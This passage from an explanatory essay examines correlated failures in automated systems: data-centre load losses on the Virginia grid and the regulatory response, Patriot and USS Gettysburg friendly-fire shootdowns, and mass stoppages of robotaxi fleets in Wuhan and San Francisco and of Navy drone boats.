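A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in the same part of Virginia on February 17, 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. PJM, which runs the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, published preliminary findings on the 2026 event. After a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused other data centres using 1,099 MW to leave the grid as well. Demand across PJM's whole area fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Operators reduced generation and brought the grid back within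 its limits in nine minutes.

The second wave makes this event more worrying than the one in 2024. Sites in the first wave reacted separately to the same fault, but sites in the second reacted to other sites leaving the grid, which is a cascade. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 more, so the disturbance faded. That ratio comes from a single event and could be higher where data centres are more concentrated or the grid is weaker.

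*Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) quotes an executive who thinks that losing 2,600 MW at once in West Texas could bring down the grid across the whole region. His company sells backup power designed to prevent this, so he has a reason to stress the danger. But ERCOT, the state's grid operator, also warned that without new rules these losses would grow and could make frequency and voltage unstable.

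### New rules for large computing loads

The obvious remedy is to make data centres "ride through" brief disturbances, staying connected unless a disturbance is too long or too severe. PJM notes that wind and solar plants had a similar problem because their owners had set them to disconnect during minor faults. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019.

Data centres have had less reason to cooperate. An owner who sets the controls to disconnect early protects expensive computers, while the grid and its other customers bear most of the risk. A Texas cryptocurrency group also told Webb that complying with rules to stay connected would cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. At that price, upgrading sites with as much load as those that disconnected in July 2026 would cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. The per-megawatt figure comes from an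 opponent of the rules, and sites that only need different settings should be much cheaper to fix.

NERC began by issuing an alert in September 2025 that recommended how utilities should study, connect and operate large loads. The replies showed that the risks needed immediate action, and NERC (2026) acknowledged that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses. In January it published a review of cryptocurrency mines that had reduced their demand after voltage dips.

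On May 4, 2026, it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, with seven "essential actions". It advised utilities and grid planners to collect each site's protection settings, include them in simulations, and work out how much demand a single fault could remove. It also advised them to test new sites, where possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%, and to install instruments that record how the sites respond. If an owner converted a site to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, they were advised to repeat their studies. Companies had to report what they had done but faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

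On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US grid, ordered NERC to submit the first binding rules for computational loads by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The drafts that NERC (2026) published for comment cover how sites connect, what data they share, and how they coordinate their protection with the grid's. The drafts had passed their final industry vote by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC sent a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

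According to PJM's account of the July event, these first rules will not set minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC expects to add in 2027. Some regions have moved faster. Texas regulators voted 5–0 on July 9, 2026, to require ride-through from large computing sites that had received approval to start up since mid-November 2025. ERCOT can order noncompliant sites to disconnect. In September, PJM (2026) proposed requirements for both new and existing sites, with a transition plan for the existing ones.

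The size limit may also cause trouble. The October version of NERC's rules applied to sites of at least 50 MW with high-voltage connections, whereas its May proposal would have registered sites from 20 MW. A limit spares small businesses the paperwork, but the size of a common-cause failure depends on the combined size of the sites that share a setting. Fifty 40 MW sites with the same counting rule could remove 2,000 MW together. Spain's household solar panels are an extreme example, since each was tiny but many dropped out during the same voltage rise.

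A data centre can disturb the grid even when it stays connected. During AI training, thousands of chips may calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's demand swings. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* cites a paper in which scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned that such swings could physically damage grid equipment. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) mentions significant oscillations as well as sudden losses, and says both happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

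### AI in grid control

AI already affects grids through the electricity it uses. It also helps run them, most visibly in forecasting. In 2019 Google announced that a DeepMind neural network was predicting the output of 700 MW of Google's US wind capacity 36 hours ahead. Britain's grid operator has worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix on machine-learning forecasts of solar power.

Dispatch, the task of deciding how much each power station should produce, has traditionally relied on optimisation programs that use an explicit model of the grid. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the programs' results more quickly. The French grid operator RTE has also run competitions in which programs learn by trial and error to control a simulated grid directly and keep it working after lines fail.

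None of the investigations of the Ohio, Iberian or Virginia events identified machine learning as a cause. This is only weak evidence that AI control would be safe, because the relays, generators and backup systems that disconnected operated on fixed settings.

If a program overestimates tomorrow's wind, operators have hours to notice and can keep other power stations ready, but a mistake by a program that controls voltage directly could cause damage within seconds. A learned controller installed at many batteries or data centres could also make them all disconnect at the same time, as the counting rule did in Virginia. Engineers would find that flaw harder to spot in advance than a rule such as "three dips in a minute" in a settings file.

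Faster automation might still have helped in Spain, where people could not connect the remaining reactors in time. A simple automatic switch could have connected them without AI, but it would have needed careful design because the voltage was swinging in both directions that day and operators had disconnected some of the reactors for good reason.

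## Why do air-defence networks shoot down friendly aircraft?

An air-defence system can shoot down a friendly aircraft that briefly resembles a missile. Relays made a similar mistake in the Ohio blackout, when they disconnected power lines that had no fault because heavy current and low voltage resemble a short circuit. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, in attacks the military calls fratricide.

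The Patriot computers compared radar tracks with criteria engineers had written in advance, so these are cases of conventional automation. The cases are relevant to AI because the soldiers had very little time to check a computer's label for something they couldn't see.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where two soldiers watch screens. The computer classifies each object the radar tracks as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. To recognise friendly aircraft, the battery uses identification friend or foe (IFF). It sends a radio query, and a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with the right code. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

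*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

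The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time to manage each step by hand.

### The Tornado and the F-16

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry and analyses the accident with STAMP, Leveson's method for finding failures of control.

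The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery sent an encrypted IFF query and received no answer. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown.

The battery could also have checked the simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded them. They normally arrived over a data link from battalion headquarters, and the equipment for that link was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. So the Tornado's safety depended on a single device, which both its crew and the Patriot crew believed was working.

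The RAF inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. In ten seconds, a crew can do little except accept or reject the computer's label, without the second look that a minute allows.

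The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Theodore Postol, a weapons analyst at MIT, questioned this account in The Register's *Patriot missile*. He pointed out that the only anti-radiation missile in the area was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado was flying slower than sound. Broad criteria might explain why the computer did not distinguish between them. Postol also inferred that the battery's data recorder had been off. If so, nobody could confirm that the battery had queried the Tornado properly.

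The day after a Patriot crew mistook a friendly aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a HARM anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured no one, Fox News and The Register reported.

Here each side's sensor was detecting the other side's weapon. A missile may follow a radar lock, so a lock gives a pilot a reason to shoot first. An approaching HARM would have given the battery a reason to fire in self-defence. This feedback loop ended after one shot, but other pilots were also reacting to Patriot radars. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an account of aircrews manoeuvring hard and asking radar aircraft to help get Patriot batteries to break their locks.

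### The F/A-18

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported US Central Command's findings on the loss of a Navy F/A-18 on April 2, 2003. Two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile. The battery told the command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected the aircraft and judged that the supposed missile was heading towards it. The operators at all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two Patriot missiles then destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

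In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, gave more detail, partly from unnamed sources. He reported that the symbol on the second battery's display showed that several batteries were tracking the missile. The display also gave a launch point in Iraq and predicted that the missile would hit the battery. Another screen would have shown whether the object was flying as fast as a missile, but the launchers fired before anyone could check it.

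After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. When the false missile appeared, the officer in charge at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But once a launcher was ready, nothing prevented the computer from firing automatically, and the system fired.

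According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered a launch, but Riggs's sources and Hawley say the order was to ready the launchers. If they are right, a precaution taken after the first accident helped cause the second, because it gave a routine order the effect of an order to fire. Perrow's theory predicts this kind of interaction between a safeguard and the system it protects.

Investigators also disagreed about blame. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. An Army board recommended that the officer who gave the order be reprimanded for not destroying the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any punishment.

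A third battery, about 100 miles to the south, nearly shot down the other F/A-18, which had also begun to appear on screen as a missile. Riggs's sources say its officers had orders to launch but also had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire. The day after White's death, the battery that had been defending itself saw what looked like 15 missiles at once, probably friendly aircraft, and lost contact with the command post. Its crew had authority to fire but did nothing because they no longer trusted the computer.

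### How much is one alarm worth?

Even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms when real missiles are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

Suppose one flight in 10,000 caused a convincing false missile track. There would then be about 4 false alarms to go with the 9 real ones:

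41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4.1, and 9 ÷ (9 + 4.1) ≈ 69%.

The system would correctly classify 99.99% of the friendly flights, yet nearly a third of its missile alarms would be false. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the system would still have produced 4 false alarms, but more than 99% of its alarms would have been real. The Board thought Patriot's automatic operation suited such heavy missile attacks rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

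The real figures were of the same order as those in this example. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, 2 of them at friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were mistakes, or about one mistaken engagement for every 20,000 flights. The error rate was much higher for alarms than for launches. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, and even with only 200, about 4% of the missiles shown on screen would have been real. Crews evidently learned to dismiss most of these false tracks, but Riggs's sources say that the one for White's aircraft did not resemble any they had seen before.

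Soldiers expected chemical warheads, and a single missed missile could have killed far more people than a mistaken launch. If a crew had to decide at once, firing might therefore be the better choice even if the chance that the alarm was real was 69% or much lower. But when false alarms are this common, taking even a few seconds to check the target's speed can save a life.

### What did the second report add?

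A second radar's report makes an alarm more believable only if that radar would probably not have made the same mistake. If the second radar always detects real missiles, it will confirm all 9 in the example, so the value of its confirmation depends on how many of the 4.1 false alarms it also confirms.

| How often the second radar repeats a false alarm | False alarms that both radars report | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
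|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 (independent errors) | 0.0004 | Over 99.99% |
| One time in ten | 0.4 | 96% |
| Half the time | 2 | 81% |
| Every time | 4.1 | 69% |

In the last row, the second report adds no information, even though the crew has heard the same alarm twice. The formulas engineers use for voting among backup sensors also depend on how independent the sensors' errors are.

The reports about White's aircraft were far from independent. Both batteries were the same type of system and were observing the same small region of sky. The command post labelled the track a missile after hearing from the first battery, and the second crew could see on its display that other batteries were tracking it. The two crews and the command post agreed, but they may all have been relying on one error. Their growing confidence would have been reasonable if the reports had been independent, but the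 display, as Riggs describes it, did not show whether they were.

### Postol's informed guess

Central Command's summary did not explain why the radars indicated a missile. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol offered the unofficial hypothesis that Patriot radars had interfered with one another.

A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that takes t seconds comes from an object at a distance of ct/2. Suppose a second radar of the same type, in the same operating mode, is tracking the same aircraft. Its pulse also bounces off the aircraft, and some of it reaches the first radar shortly after the first radar's own echo. If the first radar treats this late pulse as its own, it records a second object farther away, which Postol calls a ghost target.

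Postol's example uses a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 km in that time, so the ghost appears 15 km beyond the aircraft.

The ghost also appears higher than the real aircraft and can seem to move faster. If an aircraft is 10 km up and 20 km from the radar in a straight line, a ghost in the same direction but 35 km away appears 17.5 km up, higher than most aircraft fly. If the aircraft crosses the radar's field of view at Mach 0.85, the ghost covers 1.75 times the distance in the same time and seems to move at about Mach 1.5. Postol's slides show that, with the right spacing and timing, a ghost can match the height, speed and descent of a short-range Iraqi ballistic missile.

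Some evidence fits the idea that false tracks appear only when several radars operate together. Hawley writes that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen false tracks before they operated in Kuwait, where the Army had gathered many batteries. The manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce the tracks on the Patriot equipment.

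However, interference can have other sources, and Postol had to estimate where the batteries were. Riggs reports that none of the data recorders in the Patriot battalion that shot White down was working, so investigators could not replay what the radars had received. The hypothesis also isn't needed to explain the loss of the Tornado, because the aircraft's own flight path met the computer's criteria.

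If Postol is right, the second radar did more harm than good as a check, because it helped create the error it seemed to confirm. Adding radars to an area would then increase both the number of false missile detections and the number of batteries that could confirm them.

### Three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board did not settle on a single cause either. It noted that the incidents involved complicated chains of failures, often with too little data to identify exact causes, and named three shortfalls instead.

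The first was identification friend or foe (IFF), whose encrypted mode "performed very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Sixty fire units watching 41,000 flights could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures were likely to kill someone. The Board recommended fixing the system and giving returning aircraft safe corridors.

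The second shortfall was poor information sharing. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the AWACS radar aircraft did not routinely exchange data and match up their tracks, although people tended to assume they did. The Board found that the communication links and software needed to do so were "simply not there". A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and sometimes even that was weak.

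The third was how Patriot worked in practice. The system was largely automatic, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. The Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new displays, software and training.

### Too little sharing and too little time

The second shortfall complicates the idea that tight coupling caused these deaths. Patriot was tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, between classification and launch, because classifying a track as a missile left almost no time and few ways to stop the process. But the batteries were only loosely connected to the people and sensors that could have corrected the classification. Someone in the coalition knew where its aircraft were, but that information did not reach the crews in time.

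The Tornado case is a clear example of too few connections. McCarthy found that the battery had no external source of identification, and questioned whether the Army should let a battery work alone where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

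In the F/A-18 shootdown, the connections that did exist spread the error from one crew to the next by carrying the word "missile" faster than the evidence against it, such as the object's speed. Similarly, in Korkali's simulations of power grids, links to a control centre could either stop a cascade or start one, depending on what the links did.

Joining more sensors together would therefore help only under certain conditions. A shared picture could have shown the Tornado as friendly, but it could also have put a ghost missile on every screen in the region. In 2007 Hawley listed an integrated battle command system among the expected improvements to Patriot, and the IBCS network that the Army tested in October 2025 now joins sensors and launchers in this way. The AI tool the Pentagon wants for identifying missiles would give each alert a confidence rating. In a case like White's, the rating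 would be useful only if it stayed the same when a second report resulted from the same mistake as the first.

### Crews trained to trust the computer

After the two shootdowns, Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school, asked how to keep soldiers alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent much of 2004 looking for an answer by reading the classified inquiries, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

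They concluded that the crews' mistakes stemmed from design decisions made years earlier. As engineers automated more of Patriot, they left the operators to handle whatever the computer could not, without working out what that was or whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not reflect this. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made the Army more confident, and it then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

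The resulting culture, in Hawley's words, emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Soldiers practised drills until they could do them without thinking, which prepared them to set up equipment but not to question how the system classified a target. The Army's board of inquiry wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

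Hawley therefore thinks that putting a person at the controls guarantees very little. An automated system supervised by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He doubts that even good training would be enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within seconds. His evidence comes from a war and Army exercises, and researchers have since tested human approval of machine decisions in experiments.

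Later tests support Hawley. In 2006 the Army tested a new command centre and new Patriot software meant to fix many of the problems of 2003. Simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". By 2017 the Army had added false tracks to its training and taught crews to question the computer, but Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

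Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a personal stake in this explanation. But the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. The crews who held fire complicate the account a little, because they presumably had similar Army training but doubted the computer when they had more time or had seen it fail. The habit of trusting the system and the shortage of time probably both contributed to White's death, and two shootdowns are too few to say which mattered more.

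Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode either. People who insisted on checking each track could not keep up with a large volley of ballistic missiles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That prevented further mistakes, but Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

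Developers, meanwhile, kept looking for technical fixes for misclassification, including more use of AI. A better classifier would reduce false alarms, but if errors became so rare that crews stopped expecting them, the remaining ones could be harder to catch.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Two decades later, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had far more equipment than a lone Patriot battery, made a similar mistake. It was responsible for the air defence of a group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. After American forces struck the Houthi movement in Yemen, the Houthis replied with drones and missiles. The cruiser then fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s as they returned on the night of December 21–22, 2024. One missile destroyed the first aircraft just after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed within one or two plane lengths of the second.

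The Navy published its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a series of weakened sensors and links:

- The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, in several different ways.
- Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times adds that it was down for about three hours that evening.
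- The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- The radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

Any one of these systems might have made up for the loss of another, but all were impaired on the same night. According to The Washington Times (2025), operators who had just come on shift didn't know about the IFF fault, so the returning aircraft looked like unknown contacts. Air Force Times reports that people aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. That belief made an aircraft without a friendly label seem likely to be an enemy. The Tornado had faced the same problem, since Patriot's computer counted the lack of an IFF answer as evidence of a missile.

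The IFF problem could also have led to a common-cause failure, with other ships misidentifying friendly aircraft in the same way. Navy officials told TWZ that the software problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that the cruiser shares with many other warships.

In the F/A-18 case of 2003, the computer apparently fired when its launchers became ready, whereas on the Gettysburg the captain decided to shoot. Investigators judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him, and found that several other people could have prevented it. The cruiser had been with the rest of its carrier strike group for only 7 of the previous 45 days and had missed the planning for that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*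 (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training and cohesion, and to a crew that did not challenge the decision firmly enough. This summary leaves out the faulty equipment, which makes the accident look more like a simple human failure than the full investigation does.

People were also slow to react to the mistake. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread through the group. But Air Force Times reports that the officer monitoring the battle for the group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

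The published findings show that a crew can have many sources of information and still lack a reliable one, and that a display is dangerous if it doesn't show which of its inputs have failed. The findings don't list AI as a cause, but an AI program that combined the same inputs would also need data on those faults.

### The losses of 2026

Fratricide continued in the war with Iran. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) attributes the losses to friendly fire.

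On December 4, 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. Slayton reports that Central Command has preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Gordon (2026), in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*, reports that the other aircraft was a fighter, whereas ground batteries made the mistakes of 2003. Iranian forces had earlier launched drones and missiles towards ships and American forces. Slayton says it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16 directly, and a full investigation is under way. No published finding shows that AI contributed to this loss or those over Kuwait.

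## What happens when a whole fleet of AI-driven machines fails together?

The shootdowns over Iraq and the Red Sea each began with a few missile batteries or one ship, but a robotaxi company can have hundreds of driverless taxis on the road with the same software, maps and remote staff. Each car observes the road through cameras and other sensors, decides what to do with learned software, and then steers and brakes. Robotaxi fleets therefore provide the most direct public evidence of how networks of AI-driven machines fail.

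When a machine can't continue safely, it enters a fallback state, which for a car usually means stopping. Between December 2025 and July 2026, large numbers of stopped robotaxis blocked streets once in Wuhan and twice in San Francisco. The trouble came mostly from things the cars had in common, and misreading the road does not seem to have been the main cause in any case.

### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

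At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, Wuhan police began to receive reports that robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had stopped in the road and would not move, according to fnnews (2026). A traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) put the number at 100 or more, while *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis* (McDee, 2026) mentions reports of as many as 200.

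Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that some cars sat in the main lanes of an expressway for over half an hour and that other drivers ran into the back of them. Police said nobody was hurt. The passengers' app still showed their trips as normal. The doors could open, but many passengers thought it too dangerous to get out into moving traffic.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) relays one passenger's account. The car set off a little jerkily, turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen told the passenger to stay inside with the seat belt on, because staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent who blamed a network fault, and got out.

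That passenger was lucky to get through, because a fault that stops a hundred cars also sends a hundred sets of passengers to the same help line. Another passenger pressed the button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

In a preliminary finding, the police called the cause a "system failure". On April 2 the city's transport bureau said it was looking for the root cause and would publish its findings. FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

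The most likely explanation is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers. An officer at the scene said that signals to about 100 cars had cut out at the same time. Wang (2026) reported for the news site Jiemian that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was likely. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published in July, states as fact that the lost connection triggered a "minimum risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. But a bad command or software update from the servers could also have stopped many cars at once, and no published finding rules that out. Either way, this looks like a common-cause failure, since nothing suggests that a fault in one car caused others to stop.

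Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. Users reported in August that they could hail cars again in three outlying districts. In late November, however, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that city officials still described road tests in one district as preparation for a phased return. The stoppage also led regulators to tell the whole industry to check its systems, and several of Baidu's competitors expanded more slowly as a result.

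### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

Three months earlier, a substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reports that robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at dark traffic lights, some in the middle of the intersection. Waymo operates hundreds of cars in the city, but it was unclear how many were on the road.

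Waymo gave its own explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

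Waymo has not published how many requests it receives or how many staff answer them, but invented figures can show how such a backlog forms. Suppose 500 cars are driving, each has a 1% chance of sending a request in any minute, and the staff can answer 15 requests a minute. On average, 5 requests arrive each minute. If the cars send them independently, more than 15 will arrive in fewer than one minute in 10,000, so the company seems to have plenty of staff.

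Now suppose a blackout raises each car's chance to 6%. About 30 requests arrive in the first minute, twice as many as the staff can answer. Cars that are already waiting send no new requests, so the queue does eventually stop growing, but only when 250 cars are in it:

6% × (500 − 250) = 15 requests a minute.

Half the fleet is then standing still, and each car waits about 17 minutes. A queue builds once the chance of a request passes 3%. Below that level the system looks fine, as in the load-sharing model. Waymo likewise writes that its confirmation checks worked well in smaller outages.

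Human approval usually loosens coupling, but here it also made hundreds of cars depend on one group of people, and the blackout caused many of the cars to need approval at the same time.

Waymo's remedy was to send the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that the cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, halving the number of requests would prevent the queue. But humans would also check fewer crossings, so more would depend on software that every car shares.

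Waymo's account may be incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, which Waymo does not mention. Some cars may therefore have waited because their requests or the replies did not get through, in which case more staff would not have helped.

### San Francisco, July 4, 2026

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again after the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 100,000 people were in the area, according to the mayor's statement in Gazetteer SF. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that videos showed at least a dozen stationary Waymos. It attributes the congestion to heavy traffic and unplanned road closures. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks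 on July 4* (2026) says dozens stalled.

Several Waymos ran out of charge, and some needed towing. An electric car in a jam still has to power its computers and air conditioning, so the longer the jam lasts, the more cars it can strand, and each stranded car prolongs the jam. This feedback loop can occur without a software fault if many cars with limited batteries are on the same streets. The Frisc reported that lines of Waymos held up cars, shuttles and city buses.

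One car also drove over a lit firework and caught fire. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Malfunction During San Francisco July 4th* (2026) records no injuries. Its summary says that the cars "malfunctioned", a word that describes driving into fireworks better than it describes a flat battery. Choosing which cars to send into a crowd, and with how much charge, is a decision about the whole fleet, so testing one car could not have revealed the battery problem.

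### Drone boats that idled together

A similar failure happened at sea in May 2025, when the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. They became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

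The Navy was launching 30 boats, but fewer may have failed. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises the same report as saying that "over a dozen" idled. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software's configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

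Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that, according to Anduril, "several" boats had to be towed because of a software fault, which was fixed before testing resumed. The company said that the failures in the news were a tiny part of thousands of tests a year, and that large exercises are the right place to find such problems. That is a reasonable defence of testing, but it doesn't answer the sailors' complaint that the company had misguided the military.

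In a separate Navy test off California that July, Reuters reported, one drone boat stalled and another from a different maker struck it, rode up over its deck and crashed back into the water. Only one boat stalled, so this was not a fleet failure, but it shows that a stalled machine can endanger the machines around it. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error.

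### Why stopping works for one car but not for a hundred

Stopping is a sensible fallback for a single car when the rest of the city is working normally. The stopped car won't hit anyone, other drivers can usually get past it, and a technician can collect it later.

Suppose a district has 2,000 stretches of street, and a typical trip uses 30 of them. If one stopped car blocks one stretch, a trip has a 98.5% chance of being clear. If a hundred cars each block a different stretch at random, the chance falls to 21%:

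(1 − 100/2,000)³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

A hundred times as many stopped cars therefore make a blocked trip about 50 times as likely, and drivers who look for another route will often find it blocked too. The example is too pessimistic in one way, because real drivers can squeeze past many stopped cars. But cars stop where there is traffic, which in Wuhan included an expressway, so the example may also understate the disruption.

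Recovery also takes longer when many cars fail at once. If a company has ten recovery teams and each needs half an hour per car, it can clear ten cars in half an hour but needs five hours to clear a hundred, even if the teams never get stuck in traffic caused by the cars.

The order of recovery can also matter. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the December blackout. Staff may have to move particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

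| Case | What the machines shared | Fallback state | How people dealt with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Probably the link to the company's servers | Stopped in the road | Police and company staff went to the cars |
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Remote staff | Waited for an answer | Waymo told them to park, then brought them back in waves |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Crowded streets and limited charge | None once the battery was flat | Some needed towing |
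| Navy drone boats, May 2025 | Control software | Idled | Crews towed them overnight |

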